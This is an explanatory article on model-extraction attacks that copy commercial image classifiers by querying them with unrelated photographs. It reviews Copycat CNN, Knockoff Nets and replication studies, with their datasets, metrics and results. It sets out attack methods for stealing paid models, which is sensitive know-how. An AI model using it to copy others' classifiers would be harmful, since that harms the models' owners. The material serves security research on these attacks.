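# Copying image classifiers by querying them with unrelated photographs

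## What it means to copy a classifier through its answers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as 200 bird species or five grades of an eye disease. Building a good one is expensive, largely because people have to collect and label thousands of pictures. Companies therefore often keep the finished classifier on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer uploads a picture, gets an answer and pays a small fee.

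Each answer reveals a little about the classifier. Someone who collects enough answers can use them, together with the pictures they sent, to train a new classifier that behaves much like the original, without seeing the original's inner workings. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The classifier under attack is the victim model and the new one is the copy, though papers also call the copy a knockoff, copycat, substitute, surrogate or thief model. In a number of experiments since 2018, attackers sent photographs that seemed to have little to do with the victim's task, and the copies were still fairly good. Researchers disagree about how much those experiments prove.

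### The classifier and the service around it

The classifiers in question are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) developers set by training on labelled examples. Near the end of the chain the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

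The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a handwritten digit, the network gives ten results, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and predicts the digit with the largest result.

Services differ in how much of this vector they return. An answer with a probability for every class is a soft label, and an answer with only the top class is a hard label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five machine-learning services, four of which returned confidence values along with the class. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) put the usual price of image recognition at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries.

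By 2017, simple models were known to be easy to extract. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the d + 1 unknown numbers in a logistic regression with d inputs by solving d + 1 equations, one per answer. They also extracted decision trees and small neural networks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues imitated image networks from hard labels alone, but they started from a handful of pictures close to the task, such as ten images of each digit. When they tried random noise instead, the imitation failed to learn. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, both from 2018, replaced those near-task pictures with ordinary photographs.

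### The task, stated formally

Orekondy and colleagues describe the attack as a two-player game. The victim's owner draws images from a distribution P_V (photographs of birds, for example), has experts label them, trains a network F_V and sells access to it. Given an image x, F_V returns a vector of K probabilities.

The attacker has a query pool, which is a large collection of unlabelled images with its own distribution P_A. From this pool the attacker picks B images, where B is the query budget, sends them to the service and records the answers. The resulting pairs form the transfer set:

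{ (x_1, F_V(x_1)), …, (x_B, F_V(x_B)) }

The attacker then chooses a network F_A and trains it until its outputs on these images are close to the recorded ones. The simplest way to pick the B images is at random. The main alternative is active learning, which uses the partly trained copy to choose the next queries.

In the strictest version of the problem, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training images or even what its classes mean. The attacker can still train a copy, because the copy only has to reproduce the victim's output numbers in the same positions. The difference between P_A and P_V does matter, because the copy trains on images from P_A but has to perform well on new images from P_V to be useful. Machine learning ordinarily depends on training data that resembles the test data, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that.

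In most experiments researchers play both sides. They train a victim on one public dataset and use another as the query pool. Orekondy and colleagues used Caltech256, CUBS200, Indoor67 and Diabetic5 for their victims. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, who repeated and extended their work, added CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Ten datasets come up again and again:

| Dataset | What it contains |
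|---|---|
| ImageNet (also ILSVRC) | 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories; the usual query pool |
| OpenImages | 9.2 million photographs from the photo site Flickr; attackers typically use a subset |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| Caltech256 | About 30,000 photographs of 256 kinds of common object |
| CUBS200 | About 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species |
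| Indoor67 | About 15,600 photographs of 67 types of indoor scene, such as casinos and kitchens |
| Diabetic5 | About 35,000 retina scans, graded by clinicians from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye damage |
| GTSRB | About 52,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes |
| MNIST | 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 small grey images of clothing, in ten classes |

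ImageNet is also used for pretraining. Developers of image networks usually start with weights that a network has already learned on ImageNet instead of random weights. Both the victims and the copies in Knockoff Nets were pretrained this way.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Of these, 38 attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, 21 on MNIST, 18 on Fashion-MNIST and 13 on GTSRB. Much of the evidence in this field therefore concerns thumbnail-sized images, most of them in only ten classes.

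### Learning from soft labels

To train the copy, the attacker needs a number that measures how far its answer is from the victim's. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. If the victim's answer is y and the copy's is ŷ, then

L(y, ŷ) = − Σ_k y_k ln ŷ_k

and training adjusts the copy's weights to bring down the average of L over the transfer set.

Suppose a victim sorts pictures into dogs, cats and trucks, and the attacker sends it a photograph of a fox. The victim returns 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck. Here are three copies that the attacker might have at this point, with the loss for each:

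| | Dog | Cat | Truck | Loss against the soft label | Loss against the hard label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.746 | 0.357 |
| Copy B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.068 | 0.357 |
| Copy C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.396 | 0.020 |

Copy A matches the victim's output exactly, so it has the lowest loss against the soft label. A hard label is the vector (1, 0, 0), so only the probability for "dog" enters the calculation. Copies A and B then tie, even though B gives "truck" a higher probability than "cat" for the fox. Copy C has the lowest loss, although it is far more confident than the victim. An attacker who sees only "dog" doesn't learn how the victim ranked the other classes or how confident it was. This missing information is a problem with a fox, which belongs to none of the three classes, because "dog" is only the least bad fit.

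The loss for Copy A is 0.746 rather than zero, which looks strange for a perfect match. The reason is that cross-entropy splits into two parts:

− Σ_k y_k ln ŷ_k = − Σ_k y_k ln y_k + Σ_k y_k ln (y_k / ŷ_k)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the victim's answer, which measures how spread out that answer is. It does not contain ŷ, so changing the copy cannot affect it, and in the example it is 0.746 for all three copies. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the copy's answer from the victim's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two answers are identical. For copies A, B and C it is 0, 0.322 and 0.650. Since the entropy is constant, any change to the copy that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, so the same weights minimise both.

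### How copying differs from distillation

Training one network on another's probabilities is older than the attack. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress large networks into small ones that take less computation to run. They called the method distillation. A large "teacher" network labels a set of images with its probabilities, and a small "student" network learns to reproduce them.

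Their explanation of why this works carries over to copying. A good classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. The small probabilities record which things the teacher treats as similar. Often they are too small to affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a "temperature" T before the softmax:

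q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the softmax temperature T flattens the distribution and increases the small probabilities. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on the MNIST test set, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's softened probabilities at T = 20, it made 74.

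They then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified most of the test 3s correctly, and it got 98.6% of them right after the researchers corrected its built-in bias towards the class "3", which is a single number. This is an early hint that a copy might learn classes it has no pictures of. The test was mild, though, because the remaining images were still handwritten digits from the same collection, and the researchers chose the size of the correction by looking at test results, which an attacker could not do.

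In distillation, the student usually trains on the teacher's own training images, and its loss has two terms, one for the true labels and one for the teacher's softened answers. An attacker has neither the images nor the true labels, so they can compute only the second term, using images from another source. Orekondy and colleagues note that the attacker also lacks the logits.

That last handicap matters less when the service returns full, precise probabilities. Anyone who receives them can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, which has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines distillation this way. At T = 2, the fox's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. This stops working once the service rounds its probabilities or leaves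 out the smallest ones, because a probability of one in a million that is returned as zero stays zero after rescaling.

### Two ways to score a copy

Relative accuracy is the copy's accuracy on the victim's test set divided by the victim's accuracy on that set. If the victim gets 80% right and the copy gets 72%, the relative accuracy is 0.90. The ratio can exceed 1. When Orekondy and colleagues queried their Caltech256 victim with its own training images, the copy reached 82.6% accuracy and the victim 78.8%, a relative accuracy of 1.05. They attributed this to the regularizing effect of soft labels.

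Relative accuracy gives credit for guessing, so the same value can mean quite different things for different victims. The Diabetic5 test set in Knockoff Nets has five equally common classes, and random guessing scores 20%. Because the victim scored only 58.1%, a copy that guessed at random would have a relative accuracy of 0.34. For the 200 bird species, the equivalent figure is below 0.01.

Agreement is the share of test images on which the copy and the victim give the same top class, whether or not that class is correct. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use it as their main score in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*. Other papers call it fidelity.

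Relative accuracy and agreement can differ. If the victim and the copy each classify 80 of 100 test images correctly, relative accuracy is 1.00. Agreement is 100% if the copy makes the same 20 mistakes as the victim, but it is only 60% if the copy's 20 mistakes fall on other images, because the two then give the same answer only on the 60 images they both get right.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports a copy that was more accurate than its victim. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy, and the attack used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and hard labels. The copy reached 96.67% accuracy but agreed with the victim on only 93.50% of images. It gave the victim's answer on 98.44% of the images the victim had classified correctly and on 21.13% of those the victim had misclassified. The copy was probably more accurate because it had ImageNet pretraining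 and the victim did not.

Which score matters depends on what the attacker wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. In theft, the attacker wants a classifier that works and has no use for the victim's mistakes. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the copy to find pictures that will fool the victim, so it helps if the copy makes the same mistakes.

A trained copy can also agree with its victim only up to a point. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST with the victim's exact training set and settings, and they still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of the test set. Fixing all the random choices in training raised this only to 93.7%, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable. On images of random noise, agreement was around 60%. An agreement of 93% may therefore be close to the best that training can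 achieve on a given task, and it applies only to the kind of image tested.

### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on copying regularly say that an attack used out-of-distribution images. In-distribution images resemble those the victim was trained on. "Out-of-distribution" can then mean two things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them.

Calling images "out-of-distribution" can mean that they come from a different collection or that they show different things. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that it follows the field in using the term loosely, for any data from a different distribution. But it uses the second sense when it asks how questions about a dog could teach anyone about a building. A Flickr photograph of a sparrow is out-of-distribution in source for a bird classifier trained on pictures from elsewhere,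 even though it shows the kind of thing the classifier was trained to recognize.

Researchers usually try to measure content by class overlap, the share of the victim's classes that also occur as labelled categories in the query pool. Orekondy and colleagues found that ImageNet covers 42% of the classes in Caltech256, 15% in Indoor67, 1% in CUBS200 and none in Diabetic5. They call these figures a soft lower bound. For example, ImageNet has a category "hummingbird" and CUBS200 has three hummingbird species, but these do not count as overlap because the ImageNet label does not specify the species. The pool can therefore contain many birds even though its overlap with CUBS200 is only 1%.

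Papers also differ in how they count shared classes. Atli and colleagues write that CIFAR-10 has no labels in common with ImageNet. Later in the same paper, when explaining how well they could tell attack queries from normal ones, they say that CIFAR-10 contains the same families of classes as ImageNet. Under the rule in Knockoff Nets, where "maltese dog" in the pool matches "dog" in the victim, CIFAR-10 would have at least one match, since "dog" is one of its ten classes. Oliynyk and colleagues faced the same problem in their survey. They classified an attack as using "non-problem-domain" data if more than half of its images did not show the victim's classes, even when some did.

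Even a picture that is foreign in both senses may be informative, as long as the victim follows the same rule there as it does on its own task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which a classifier divides a plane and only the middle stretch matters for its task. In that stretch, the boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the same line continues outside it, two well-placed queries anywhere are enough to find the line. If the boundary bends once on each side, an attacker who does not know where the middle lies needs at least six queries to map all of it, and with two further bends on each side, at least ten.

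## The view that any large set of photographs is enough

In 2018 two research groups reported that an attacker can copy an image classifier without any pictures from its task. *Copycat CNN*, by Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, describes copying classifiers of facial expressions, objects and pedestrian crossings. Orekondy and colleagues took on harder tasks, such as telling 200 bird species apart, and concluded that "any large diverse set of images makes for a good transfer set". A year later Pal and colleagues called such collections "universal thief datasets", with ImageNet as their example. If these datasets are universal, an attacker can download one collection of photographs and use it to copy many different classifiers.

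### Where the idea came from

Correia-Silva and colleagues started from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a neural network's answer. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had also shown in 2015 that networks classify pictures that people cannot recognize with high confidence. Correia-Silva and colleagues took these findings as signs that a network also operates on images outside its task. The training images fill a small part of the space of possible pictures, and the network assigns a class to every point in the rest of that space too.

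They then reasoned that if a network operates on pictures unrelated to its task, perhaps a second network can learn the task from such pictures. Every picture the attacker sends falls at some point in the victim's space, and the attacker learns from the answer which class that point belongs to. With enough varied pictures, the attacker should be able to trace the borders between the classes, including the parts that matter for the task.

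Adversarial examples show that a network gives answers on inputs far from its task, but not that those answers determine what it does on the task. In the toy case from Shafran and colleagues, an attacker who sees only the outer parts of a border learns little about the middle if the border bends in between. Correia-Silva and colleagues hypothesized that answers on inputs far from the task do determine what the network does on it, and tested this.

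### How Copycat CNN works

In the first of the attack's two steps, the attacker builds what Correia-Silva and colleagues call a fake dataset. The researchers collected 3,297,259 images from two versions of ImageNet and 123,403 from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, for a total of 3,420,662. They discarded the original labels, sent every image to the victim classifier, and recorded the top class it returned as the image's "stolen label". The dataset is fake in that a picture of a sofa may be labeled "angry" or "crosswalk".

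In the second step, the attacker trains the copy on these pairs. The researchers used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, for both the victim and the copy. They gave the copy a new final layer with one output per class of the victim. That layer started from random weights and the rest from pretrained ones, and they trained the copy for at most five passes through the data. They ran all of this on a desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card.

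The attacker in this design sees only hard labels, which is a severe restriction, but knows what the victim does. The researchers relied on this knowledge in two ways when copying the facial expression classifier. They started the copy from a network that had already learned to recognize faces, and they turned the 3.4 million photographs grey because most of the face databases were grey. With colour photographs the copies were about 2% less accurate.

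### Three tasks and five networks

The facial-expression victim sorted faces into seven expressions (six basic emotions and neutral). The researchers trained it on five face databases and tested it on a sixth. They trained the object victim on CIFAR-10's training images without the frogs, which left nine classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10's test images. The crosswalk victim classified satellite images by whether they contained a pedestrian crossing. Its training and test images both came from Europe.

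For each task the researchers compared five networks. The first was the victim, and the second was trained on a small set of task images with their original labels, which an attacker could do without stealing anything. The other three were copies trained on the victim's answers, one to the small task set, one to the unrelated photographs, and one to the unrelated photographs followed by the small task set. The scores are accuracies averaged over the classes, so common classes count no more than rare ones.

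| Training images | Source of the labels | Facial expressions | Objects | Crosswalks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own training set | Original | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Small task set | Original | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Small task set | Victim | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| 3.4 million unrelated photographs | Victim | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Unrelated photographs, then small task set | Victim | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

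The copy trained only on unrelated photographs was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the victim on facial expressions, 1.3 points on objects and 0.8 points on crosswalks. Its accuracy was about 0.94, 0.99 and 0.99 times the victim's, respectively.

The crosswalk result looks the most surprising, since ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of photographs taken at ground level. Random guessing would score 50%, and the copy recovered 45.0 of the 45.8 points that the victim scored above that, so luck does not explain the result. But the task has only two classes, so the copy had only one boundary to learn.

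The object result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the photographs were not unrelated to the task. The nine classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, horse, ship and truck, which Krizhevsky, a co-creator of CIFAR-10, lists along with the frog. ImageNet contains many pictures of these objects. The small task set for this experiment was STL-10, another collection of labelled pictures, which came from ImageNet according to git-disl's *stl10 datset*, a reference page on the collection. So the "problem-domain" images and most of the "non-problem-domain" images had the same origin. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need the victim's own images or labels, but it is little evidence that an attacker can succeed without pictures of the right objects.

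Adding the small task set raised the copy's score on facial expressions from 83.0% to 87.4%, so those face pictures evidently contained something that the 3.4 million other photographs lacked. On the other two tasks, the addition made almost no difference.

### Why the small labelled set mattered

Instead of copying a classifier, an attacker can always collect some task images, label them and train a network in the ordinary way. If that works as well, there is no reason to steal. In the experiments by Correia-Silva and colleagues, the copy beat the network trained on the small labelled set on all three tasks, by half a point on facial expressions, 2.2 points on crosswalks and 11.9 points on objects.

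They also drew the stronger conclusion that a classifier's predictions, mistakes included, may matter more for reproducing it than a small set of correct labels. Their best evidence comes from two networks that were trained on the same small task set and differed only in who supplied the labels. Replacing the correct labels with the victim's answers raised accuracy by 0.9 points on facial expressions, 7.9 on objects and 2.1 on crosswalks.

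Networks surprisingly did better when trained on a victim's answers than on the correct labels, probably because the small task sets came from different sources than the test images. For crosswalks, the small set showed America and Asia, while the test images showed Europe. For objects, the small set was STL-10, and the test images came from CIFAR-10. The victims in these two tasks had trained on images from the same source as the test images, so their answers carried some information about that source. The facial-expression victim had not trained on the database that its test images came from, and its answers helped least. This pattern fits the explanation, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

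The comparison with the small labelled set is realistic, because a real attacker would also have to make do with images from elsewhere. But it does not isolate the effect of using unrelated pictures, because the unrelated pool was also vastly larger. STL-10 has 1,300 labelled pictures per class, or 11,700 for nine classes, while the unrelated pool had 3.4 million. The researchers enlarged the small sets by cropping, rotating, blurring and otherwise altering each picture, but altered versions of a photograph can't replace new ones.

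Correia-Silva and colleagues did not report how often the copies gave the same answers as the victims, so their results show that the copies worked about as well, but not that they made the same mistakes.

They acknowledged that they had tried few tasks, all with few classes (two, seven and nine). They suggested testing the method on classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes.

### An attacker who knows less

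Orekondy and colleagues made some progress in Knockoff Nets, copying victim classifiers with 256, 200, 67 and 5 classes. Earlier extraction methods did not work on networks of this size. When Orekondy and colleagues tried the approach of Tramèr and colleagues on their victims, the copies did no better than chance.

They also worked with the strictest version of the problem, in which the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training images or what its classes mean. This attacker could not have known to start from a face-recognition network or to turn the photographs grey. However, the attacker does receive soft labels.

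In the simplest version of the attack, which Orekondy and colleagues call the random strategy, the attacker draws images at random from a large pool such as ILSVRC, without repeats, until the query budget runs out. The victim's outputs don't affect which image comes next. They point out that the attacker may waste queries on dog pictures when the victim classifies birds. They also tested an adaptive strategy that uses the outputs to choose further queries. For all four victims, they kept the training settings the same, as an attacker who knows nothing about the task would have to.

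In the main experiments, the four victims and their copies all used the same 34-layer architecture, ResNet-34, although the attack does not require knowledge of the victim's architecture. The victims were trained on quite small collections: about 6,000 photographs for the birds, 14,300 for the indoor scenes, 23,300 for the Caltech objects and 34,100 for the retina scans.

### What 60,000 random photographs achieve

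Besides ILSVRC, the researchers used about 550,000 images from OpenImages, taking 2,000 from each of 600 categories. For comparison, they trained copies on each victim's outputs for its own training images. They also built a pool of 2.2 million images, combining ILSVRC, OpenImages and the training sets of all four victims, to simulate an attacker with access to every image there is. The table gives test accuracy for the random strategy, with relative accuracy in brackets. The copies in the last three columns used 60,000 queries.

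| Victim | The victim itself | Copy from the victim's own training images | Copy from ILSVRC | Copy from OpenImages | Copy from all collections combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) | 76.6% (0.97) |
| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) | 68.3% (0.89) |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) | 68.3% (0.91) |
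| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) | 48.9% (0.84) |

For ILSVRC and OpenImages, relative accuracy runs from 0.81 to 0.96. The reference copies show that a copy can fall short of its victim even when it learns from the victim's own training images. For birds, that copy scored 6.2 points below the victim. Using random ImageNet photographs instead lowered the score by only another 2.3 points, so most of the shortfall did not come from using unrelated photographs.

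In this comparison, the attacker made up for less suitable pictures by sending ten times as many. The ImageNet copy for birds learned from 60,000 images, and the reference copy learned from only about 6,000. On the other three tasks, the drop from switching to ImageNet was larger, between 6.6 and 7.9 points.

The combined pool gives this view some unexpected support. It contained every image the victims had trained on, yet copies made with it were at most 1.8 points better than those made with ILSVRC alone. This is probably because the victims' training images were so heavily outnumbered. About 6,000 of the 2.2 million images came from the bird victim's training set, so a random draw of 60,000 would include only about 160 of them.

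The retina scans are the hardest case, since neither ILSVRC nor OpenImages has a category for them. Random guessing would score 20%. Above that baseline, the ILSVRC copy recovered 27.7 of the victim's 38.1 points, or 73%, compared with 82% when using raw accuracy. It is still striking that a copy could learn to grade diabetic eye damage to any useful extent from holiday photographs and pictures of dogs. But it was right less than half the time, which would make it a poor substitute for the victim, which was itself right only 58% of the time.

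Orekondy and colleagues based their claim about "any large diverse set" on the similarity of the ILSVRC and OpenImages columns, which never differ by more than 0.04 in relative accuracy. The largest gap is 3.4 points, on indoor scenes, and with only about 1,300 test images, some of that could be chance. The two columns show that ImageNet has no special advantage as a query pool. But they are limited support for "any", because both pools contain everyday photographs covering hundreds of labelled categories. An equally large pool of satellite images, drawings or X-rays could give quite different results.

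Comparing these figures with the higher ones from Copycat CNN is risky because the Brazilian group behind Copycat CNN sent 57 times as many pictures, received less information per picture and copied classifiers with far fewer classes. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their survey partly because researchers had no shared recommendations for designing and evaluating such attacks.

### What the copy learns from

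The transfer sets look like nonsense to a person. Orekondy and colleagues printed some ImageNet photographs with the victim's outputs, for classes that did not appear in the copy's training photographs. The Caltech256 victim gave one photograph a probability of 0.96 for "tomato". It gave another 0.43 for "tomato" and 0.12 for "welding mask", and a third 0.27 for "tomato" and 0.18 for "dice". The bird victim, which assigns every image to a bird species, gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.95 for "cactus wren". The researchers describe these image-label pairs as semantically incoherent.

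They also printed the copy's answers to real pictures of the same classes from the victim's test set. Each row below has three examples of each kind.

| Class | Victim's probability for this class on three ImageNet photographs | Copy's probability for this class on three real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.96, 0.43, 0.27 | 0.94, 0.41, 0.10 (wrong: "mushroom") |
| Floppy disk | 0.77, 0.46, 0.18 | 0.74, 0.61, 0.08 (wrong: "iPod") |
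| Cactus wren | 0.95, 0.88, 0.33 | 0.86, 0.82, 0.20 (wrong: "geococcyx", a roadrunner) |
| Lincoln's sparrow | 0.82, 0.49, 0.32 | 0.64, 0.50, 0.10 (wrong: "Henslow's sparrow") |
| Prison cell | 0.52, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.83, 0.52, 0.17 (wrong: "wine cellar") |

The test examples are illustrations, with one error in each row, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the copy is right. But they show that a network can give a picture of a real tomato a score of 0.94 for "tomato" after learning that label from pictures of other things.

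This is possible because the victim's answers depend on how strongly the features of a picture count towards each class. Some class must come out on top even when none fits, as with the fox that came out as "dog", so the top class may not be what the picture shows. Suppose that smooth, round, red surfaces push the victim towards "tomato". Any photograph with such a surface will then get a raised probability for "tomato", whether it shows a balloon or a traffic light. After training on thousands of answers like this, the copy responds to the same features in the same way. A real tomato has all of these features, so the copy gives it a high score.

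Orekondy and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to check this account, but some details fit it. For the "tomato" photographs, the victim's next most likely labels included grapes, a boxing glove and a bowling ball, all rounded and mostly smooth. The copy also made sensible mistakes, such as treating a wine cellar as similar to a prison cell and confusing one sparrow with another. A shorter version of the paper shows the copy mistaking Homer Simpson for Superman, another cartoon character, although it classified 92% of the Homer Simpson test pictures correctly without having trained on any pictures of him.

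The retina victim graded ordinary photographs just as readily, giving one ImageNet picture 0.73 for "no disease" and another 0.73 for "severe". The copy's answers to real scans were uneven. Among the scans that Orekondy and colleagues show, it correctly graded one scan of the most advanced stage with a probability of 0.99, but its top probability was never above 0.57 on those it correctly graded "no disease", "moderate" or "severe". Small lesions and abnormal blood vessels separate one grade from the next, and everyday photographs plausibly contain few things that resemble them.

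Copycat CNN uses hard labels, so all three tomato photographs would get only the label "tomato". The copy then has to learn the strength of each feature from how often the label appears across a great many pictures.

### The follow-up with seven tasks

Three years later, in a journal article with the same main title, *Copycat CNN*, the Brazilian group asked whether random unlabelled data are enough (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2021). They again used only hard labels and extended the experiments from three tasks to seven, with up to 101 classes.

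The 2018 attack had assumed that the attacker knew the average training image, which developers often subtract from every input, and the researchers also dropped this assumption. After removing duplicates, they had 3,088,392 ImageNet and COCO images. Since a victim may give most of these the same few labels, they balanced the classes by repeating images with rare labels and dropping some with common ones.

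The table shows each victim's accuracy and the relative accuracy of two copies, one trained on the victim's outputs for a small task set and the other on its outputs for the unrelated photographs.

| Task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy from small task set | Copy from unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 69.2% | 0.583 | 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 0.842 | 1.000 |
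| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 0.945 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Objects | 9 | 95.2% | 0.944 | 0.984 |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.997 |

The unrelated photographs gave better results in every row. The digits are perhaps the best evidence for the view, because the victim classified handwriting, while ImageNet and COCO are collections of photographs. The results on human actions resolve the earlier worry about the number of classes, at least up to 101. On that task, a network trained in the ordinary way on the small labelled set reached 29.7%, while the copy trained with unrelated photographs reached about 67%.

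The human-actions row has the same weakness as the 2018 comparison. The small task set had about 101,000 images and the unrelated pool about 3 million, so the attacker with unrelated photographs had some 30 times as many answers to learn from. The row shows that quantity can make up for a lack of relevance, but relevance can still help. When the researchers trained the copy on both sets, it needed fewer unrelated images on some tasks to reach its best accuracy.

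Relative accuracy on facial expressions rose from 0.937 in the first paper to 0.981 in the second, against a victim of the same accuracy. Correia-Silva and colleagues had changed several things at once and did not say which caused the improvement. To see how much the result depended on chance, they trained the facial-expression victim three times from different random starting points and copied each version. The copies' relative accuracy averaged 0.967, with a standard deviation of 0.013. The improvement is probably real, but differences of about 0.01 between rows of the table mean little.

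They also looked for direct evidence that unrelated photographs reach the right parts of the victim's space. For the digits and the facial expressions, they took the 4,096 numbers that the victim computes for each image just before its logits and used t-SNE, a standard technique, to plot each image as a point on a plane. Unrelated photographs appeared next to training images of the class that the victim had assigned to them. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis.

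The drawing is less convincing than it sounds because of how it was made. The unrelated photographs in it were chosen for being close to the training images: for each training image in the sample, three were picked from its neighbours with the same label. The two groups were also rescaled separately, each by its own average and spread, which removes any overall shift between them. The drawing therefore shows that some unrelated photographs lie near the task's images, but not how many do.

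The researchers also compared which parts of a picture the two networks relied on, using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back to the pixels that contributed most to it. On faces, both the victim and the copy relied on the areas around the mouth and eyes, and on digits both relied on the outline and the inside of the digit. The match was poorest for human actions, the task with the lowest relative accuracy. The researchers judged the matches by eye from a few examples, but the similarities make it less likely that the copies reached their scores through some unrelated shortcut.

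Correia da Silva's doctoral thesis on the method, *Copycat CNN* (2023), also reports the results for the seven tasks as F1-scores, which account for both false alarms and misses. Every copy's F1-score was above 96.4% of its victim's.

The pool of random images has to consist of natural photographs, which contain edges, textures and shapes that the victim classifier responds to in different ways. When Correia-Silva and colleagues replaced the photographs with 3 million images of random pixels, the victims assigned so many of them to a few classes that the researchers could not assemble even a roughly balanced training set. Papernot and colleagues had earlier had similar trouble with noise.

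Photographs can also fail if the victim never assigns any of them to a particular class, because an attacker who sees only top classes then has no examples of that class for training the copy. In all seven tasks, the photographs produced enough labels for every class, but the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for other classifiers.

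## The view that success depends on what the attacker already has

Other researchers accept that the copies are good but doubt that the unrelated photographs are the reason. They suspect that the attackers in these experiments had easily overlooked advantages: a network pretrained on the right kind of image, a service that returns a probability for every class, or a query pool that already contains pictures close to the task. An attacker without those advantages might get a much worse copy from the same number of photographs.

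### Repeating Knockoff Nets

Atli and colleagues wanted to know when Knockoff Nets is a realistic threat, so they first checked that it works. They rebuilt three of the original victims and added two more, one for traffic signs (GTSRB) and one for CIFAR-10. As in the original, all victims and copies started as ResNet-34s with pretrained weights. The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had used 60,000 random ones. The table compares the two groups' accuracies, with relative accuracy in brackets.

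| Victim's dataset | Victim, repeated | Copy, repeated | Victim, original | Copy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 74.6% | 72.2% (0.97) | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96) |
| CUBS200 | 77.2% | 70.9% (0.91) | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89) |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 53.5% (0.75) | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82) |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97) | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93) | – | – |

The results for objects and birds match closely. The results for retina scans are less clear, because the new copy was more accurate than the original one but further behind its victim. Atli and colleagues attribute this to the transfer sets, which two different victims had labelled. The test sets also differed, so little can be concluded from comparing the two rows of percentages. Orekondy and colleagues tested on 1,000 scans, 200 for each grade, while Atli and colleagues tested on 21,278, after processing the collection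 to make the grades less uneven.

The traffic sign result supports the first view. The copy got 94.8% right across 43 classes, even though Atli and colleagues found no labels in common between GTSRB and ImageNet.

A later experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the table. To study how much the detail of the answers matters, Atli and colleagues again trained copies on full probabilities from the same five victims. Relative accuracy was 0.71 for birds and 0.75 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 and 0.93 before. They don't explain the difference. Something in the set-up evidently changed the result by about 0.2, more than the gap between most of the attacks compared in this field.

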